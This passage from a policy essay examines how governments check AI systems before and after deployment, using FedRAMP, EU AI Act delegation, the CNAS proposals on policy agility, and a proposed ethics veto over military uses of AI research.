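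These deadlines are dangerous when the reviewing office is overloaded. Suppose it receives 40 files a month and can read 30. A 30-day deadline would let ten systems a month go ahead without anyone reading their files, which would otherwise wait in a growing queue. If the office misses the deadline for a system that could do serious harm, the file should go to a named senior official for a decision.

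### Accepting another agency's approval

The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud services. Agencies still sign their own authorisations to operate, but they can rely on FedRAMP's security review. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, announced that average approval times had fallen from over a year to about five weeks (GSA, 2025). By July 2025, FedRAMP had completed 114 approvals that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total.

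These figures measure the speed of the reviews, not their quality. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees left after cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, and that former staff call it a rubber stamp. GSA says it has strengthened oversight.

FedRAMP's newer, more automated process, 20x, was itself slow to arrive. The first entry-level certification came more than 17 months after the programme's announcement, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. By November 2026 nearly 100 products had begun the process. Companies may also decline to reuse earlier assessments. No pilot participant wanted to do so, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, even with assessments such as the SOC 2 audits common in the private sector.

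Microsoft's GCC High, cloud services for sensitive government data, shows how a shared approval can fail. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, and FedRAMP then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted. ProPublica found that reviewers never got the detail they wanted, even for email. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that no standard existed for the diagrams. Agencies could use the product during the review, and its use spread for nearly five years. FedRAMP approved it in late 2024, largely because so many agencies already relied on it, although an internal report recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

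FedRAMP could still formally refuse approval, but by then a refusal would have disrupted much of the government. An agency that allows use during a review should cap the number of users and end permission on a set date unless the reviewers approve.

An office that accepts another office's approval of an AI model also accepts the purpose the model was approved for. Homeland Security's new AI policy tells its offices to share AI models. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that one office may reuse a model that reviewers cleared for a different mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). The original privacy review may not apply to the new use, even if the security review does.

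### Expiry dates and emergency powers

An expiry date makes a rule's supporters defend it again, which helps when the rule may soon be out of date. But it also lets opponents who lack the votes to repeal the rule end it by blocking its renewal. The main powers of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct parts of American industry, had lapsed without renewal by 1 November 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

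A scheduled review is a milder alternative, because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) provided for a review every six months. Canada later lengthened the interval to two years, which suggests six months was too short for officials to learn much and rewrite the rules.

Expiry dates are most useful for exceptions. Under the White House rules, an agency's chief AI officer must recertify each waiver every year, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Homeland Security's policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including bans on certain uses. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so annual recertification probably still applies to safeguards the White House requires. But Wilkinson quotes Bowman's objection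 that the officer can lift the department's own bans with no outside review, public notice or end date.

Emergency powers are safer if lawmakers agree on their limits before an emergency. In the EU, police and civil protection authorities may start using a high-risk AI system without authorisation if public security or life is under urgent threat. They must request authorisation during the use or soon after it. If the authorising body refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results, according to activeMind.legal. This rule protects people only if that body is willing to refuse a system the police already rely on.

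American cyber officials have used such a power quickly. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a serious flaw, as Egan and colleagues recount. The law limits these orders to the least intrusive measures for the shortest practicable time. Broader powers are harder to end. Presidents kept renewing the 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades.

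### Audits in place of permission

An audit after launch examines how a system handles real cases, which can only be predicted before launch. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were already using, and only three met all its basic requirements. The audit found faults that earlier checks had missed or allowed, but people had already been subject to the six deficient systems.

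Auditors need good records. In September 2026 an inspector general found that the US tax agency did not consistently track its data-quality checks on high-impact AI (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security has not met even the minimal disclosure standards the Trump administration set.

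Agencies also need staff to catch mistakes after launch. An Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency without that staff shouldn't drop a pre-launch check on the promise that people will catch mistakes later.

### Three systems, three answers

The table applies the five questions to a drafting assistant, a benefit-fraud detector and a system that suggests military targets.

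| | Drafting assistant | Fraud detector | Target suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Leaked data, errors in letters | Wrongful demands for money | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops |
| Who else might catch it | The official who signs the letter | Tribunals and courts, often years later | Commanders and military lawyers, often in a hurry |
| Can the agency undo it? | Mostly, but not a leak | It can refund money, but not undo distress | No |
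| Time the check needs | Days, if another agency has approved the tool | Weeks for a legal opinion and a trial | Months at first, then days for each new version |
| Ways around the check | Staff use a free chatbot | Managers set aside legal advice | A senior official waives it |
| Decision | Speed up, then audit | Keep, and run reviews together | Keep, with a narrow emergency route |

A long approval process for the drafting assistant mostly drives staff to tools nobody has checked. The department should accept a shared security approval, tell staff what they may paste into the tool, and audit a sample of its use. Connecting the assistant to case files later would make it a different system that needs a new review.

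Before launch, the fraud detector needs a legal opinion from someone its managers can't overrule, because Robodebt's main fault was legal and officials set the warnings aside. Meanwhile, technical staff can test the detector on old cases without sending anyone a demand. The test can be short. In Michigan, 85% of the fully automatic findings were wrong, so checking three at random would have had about a 99.7% chance of turning up at least one error. But the people checking must apply the correct law, since anyone who accepted Robodebt's income averaging would have marked its debts as correct. After launch, staff should confirm each finding before the agency asks for money, and the agency should decide in advance what error rate will make it stop using the detector.

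A mistaken strike can't be undone, which favours testing a targeting system before using it. But delay may lead to deaths if an enemy is quicker, so the army should do most of the testing before a war. It can run every new version of the model on a set of past cases with known answers. For emergencies, it could follow a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior officials' review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive may not cover a system that only suggests targets to a person, but the same rule would suit it.

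The same office may be involved in all three decisions. A security team could accept another agency's approval in the first case and insist on its own tests in the third. A reform that gave every security review 30 days would be too slow for the assistant and perhaps too fast for the targeting system.

### Letting other bodies write the rules

The five questions work less well for laws, because a parliament or president does not exist to check for one particular harm. Removing these veto points usually means changing the constitution. Governments that want faster AI rules more often pass a broad law and let another body fill in the details.

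The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act do this for AI built into products. The Commission may limit some of the Act's duties where other European laws already protect people equally well, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Its decisions will take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

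Egan and colleagues write that American agencies usually take two or three years to make a rule. Agencies can move faster by issuing an uncontroversial rule that takes effect unless anyone objects, or an interim rule that takes effect before they invite comments. Critics say that agencies use interim rules to rush through disputed policies. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA took another shortcut in October 2026 by issuing AI purchasing terms that contracting staff could use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking.

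Delegation moves power from elected bodies to agencies, and veto player theory predicts that it moves most when those bodies disagree. If one lawmaking body wants AI rules set at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and another wants 8, they can't agree to change any rule in between, so an agency can choose freely within that range. If both wanted 6, they could agree to overturn anything else. Lawmakers are most tempted to delegate when they are deadlocked, which is also when they have the least control over what the agency does.

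The EU reduces this problem by letting either the Parliament or the Council block a delegated rule on its own. The US Congress can't reserve that right for one chamber, because the Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in 1983. Congress can still write narrow limits into the law or make the delegated power expire. The case against delegation is also weaker when the alternative is no rule, because AI companies, which are also unelected, then make the decisions.

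America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models, but no statute establishes it. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise it, partly to protect its mission from later administrations. A statute would make CAISI's expertise more durable, but would also make the body harder to redirect if it performed badly.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Competing bodies might adapt faster than one regulator, but they might also compete to be lenient. The proposal includes safeguards against this, and FedRAMP shows why they matter. Companies pay the outside firms that assess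 their products for FedRAMP. According to a former reviewer quoted by ProPublica, two firms assessing Microsoft's GCC High privately told the programme that they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, stands by its official assessment, which recommended GCC High.

### The CNAS proposals for policy agility

CNAS published its proposals in November 2025. By "policy agility" Egan and colleagues mean the ability to change rules quickly when AI creates a new risk. They make four recommendations:

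- a permanent working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council;
- playbooks, written in advance, that list the legal powers available for each kind of AI emergency and who must decide;
- regular reports to Congress, quarterly at first, with specified events triggering a fuller report;
- work with allies to align their responses.

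These measures leave every legislative veto point in place. They are meant to shorten the stage before a proposal reaches the legislature, when officials are still working out what has happened and what the law allows. That could save a lot of time, since the British and Swiss governments have each spent well over a year without putting an AI bill before parliament. Congress can also move fast when its members agree. Egan and colleagues point out that the CARES Act, the 2020 pandemic relief law, took slightly over a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature.

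But the pandemic had already persuaded the main players to act. A quarterly report might persuade them sooner, or they might ignore it. Playbooks also go out of date. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the national plan for cyber incidents went eight years without substantive revision. Working with allies can also cause delay if a government waits for their consent before acting at home. An exercise based on an unexpected AI incident would be a fair test if it timed how long officials take to find the right legal power with and without the playbook.

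### A proposal for binding vetoes over AI

Most of these reforms try to make checks faster, but Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose adding one in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments don't stop the military from using AI research, because nobody who writes them has the power to refuse. They propose committees that could block the transfer or deployment of research, though not its publication, when there is a credible risk of military use, abusive surveillance or breaches of international law. Members would include people from the communities most likely to be harmed. Fixed triggers, appeals and protection from retaliation would limit arbitrary refusals. Universities could write the veto into their licences, and funders could make it a condition of grants.

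A simple model supports the argument:

*share of harm prevented = documentation × enforceability × restraint*

Without a veto, the model gives a chain of *n* organisations an enforceability of 0.95^(*n*−1)/*n*, which is about 0.13 for six. At the model's default values, competition also holds restraint down to 0.15, so even perfect documentation prevents only 2% of the harm. With a veto, the model sets enforceability at 1 and restraint at whatever level the committee enforces, so a level of 0.9 prevents 90% of the harm. The model assumes this improvement rather than demonstrating it, and does not account for a captured committee or a military that goes elsewhere.

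The comparison with nuclear controls partly supports the proposal. Sahoo and colleagues credit inspections and limits on sensitive technology with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when some forecasters had expected 20 or 30. But the International Atomic Energy Agency can't impose penalties. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, where any of five nuclear powers can veto action, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Uranium and enrichment plants are also much easier to track than copies of software.

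Research ethics boards are closer to the proposed committee. The United States required them after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Researchers can't begin a study on people without a board's approval, and the board can stop a study that becomes too dangerous. But these boards protect participants and don't control how others use the results. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though they want a committee to control how results are used.

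The proposal does well on the first three of the five questions. It names a harm, few others at a university look for it, and deaths can't be undone. It does worse on how easily it can be avoided. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, and a single university's refusal would probably have less effect. A funder that covered a whole field could be harder to get around, but its unelected committee would then hold a veto over defence policy. A committee would be easier to defend if it blocked only named uses, published its reasons and had to renew each refusal after a fixed period.
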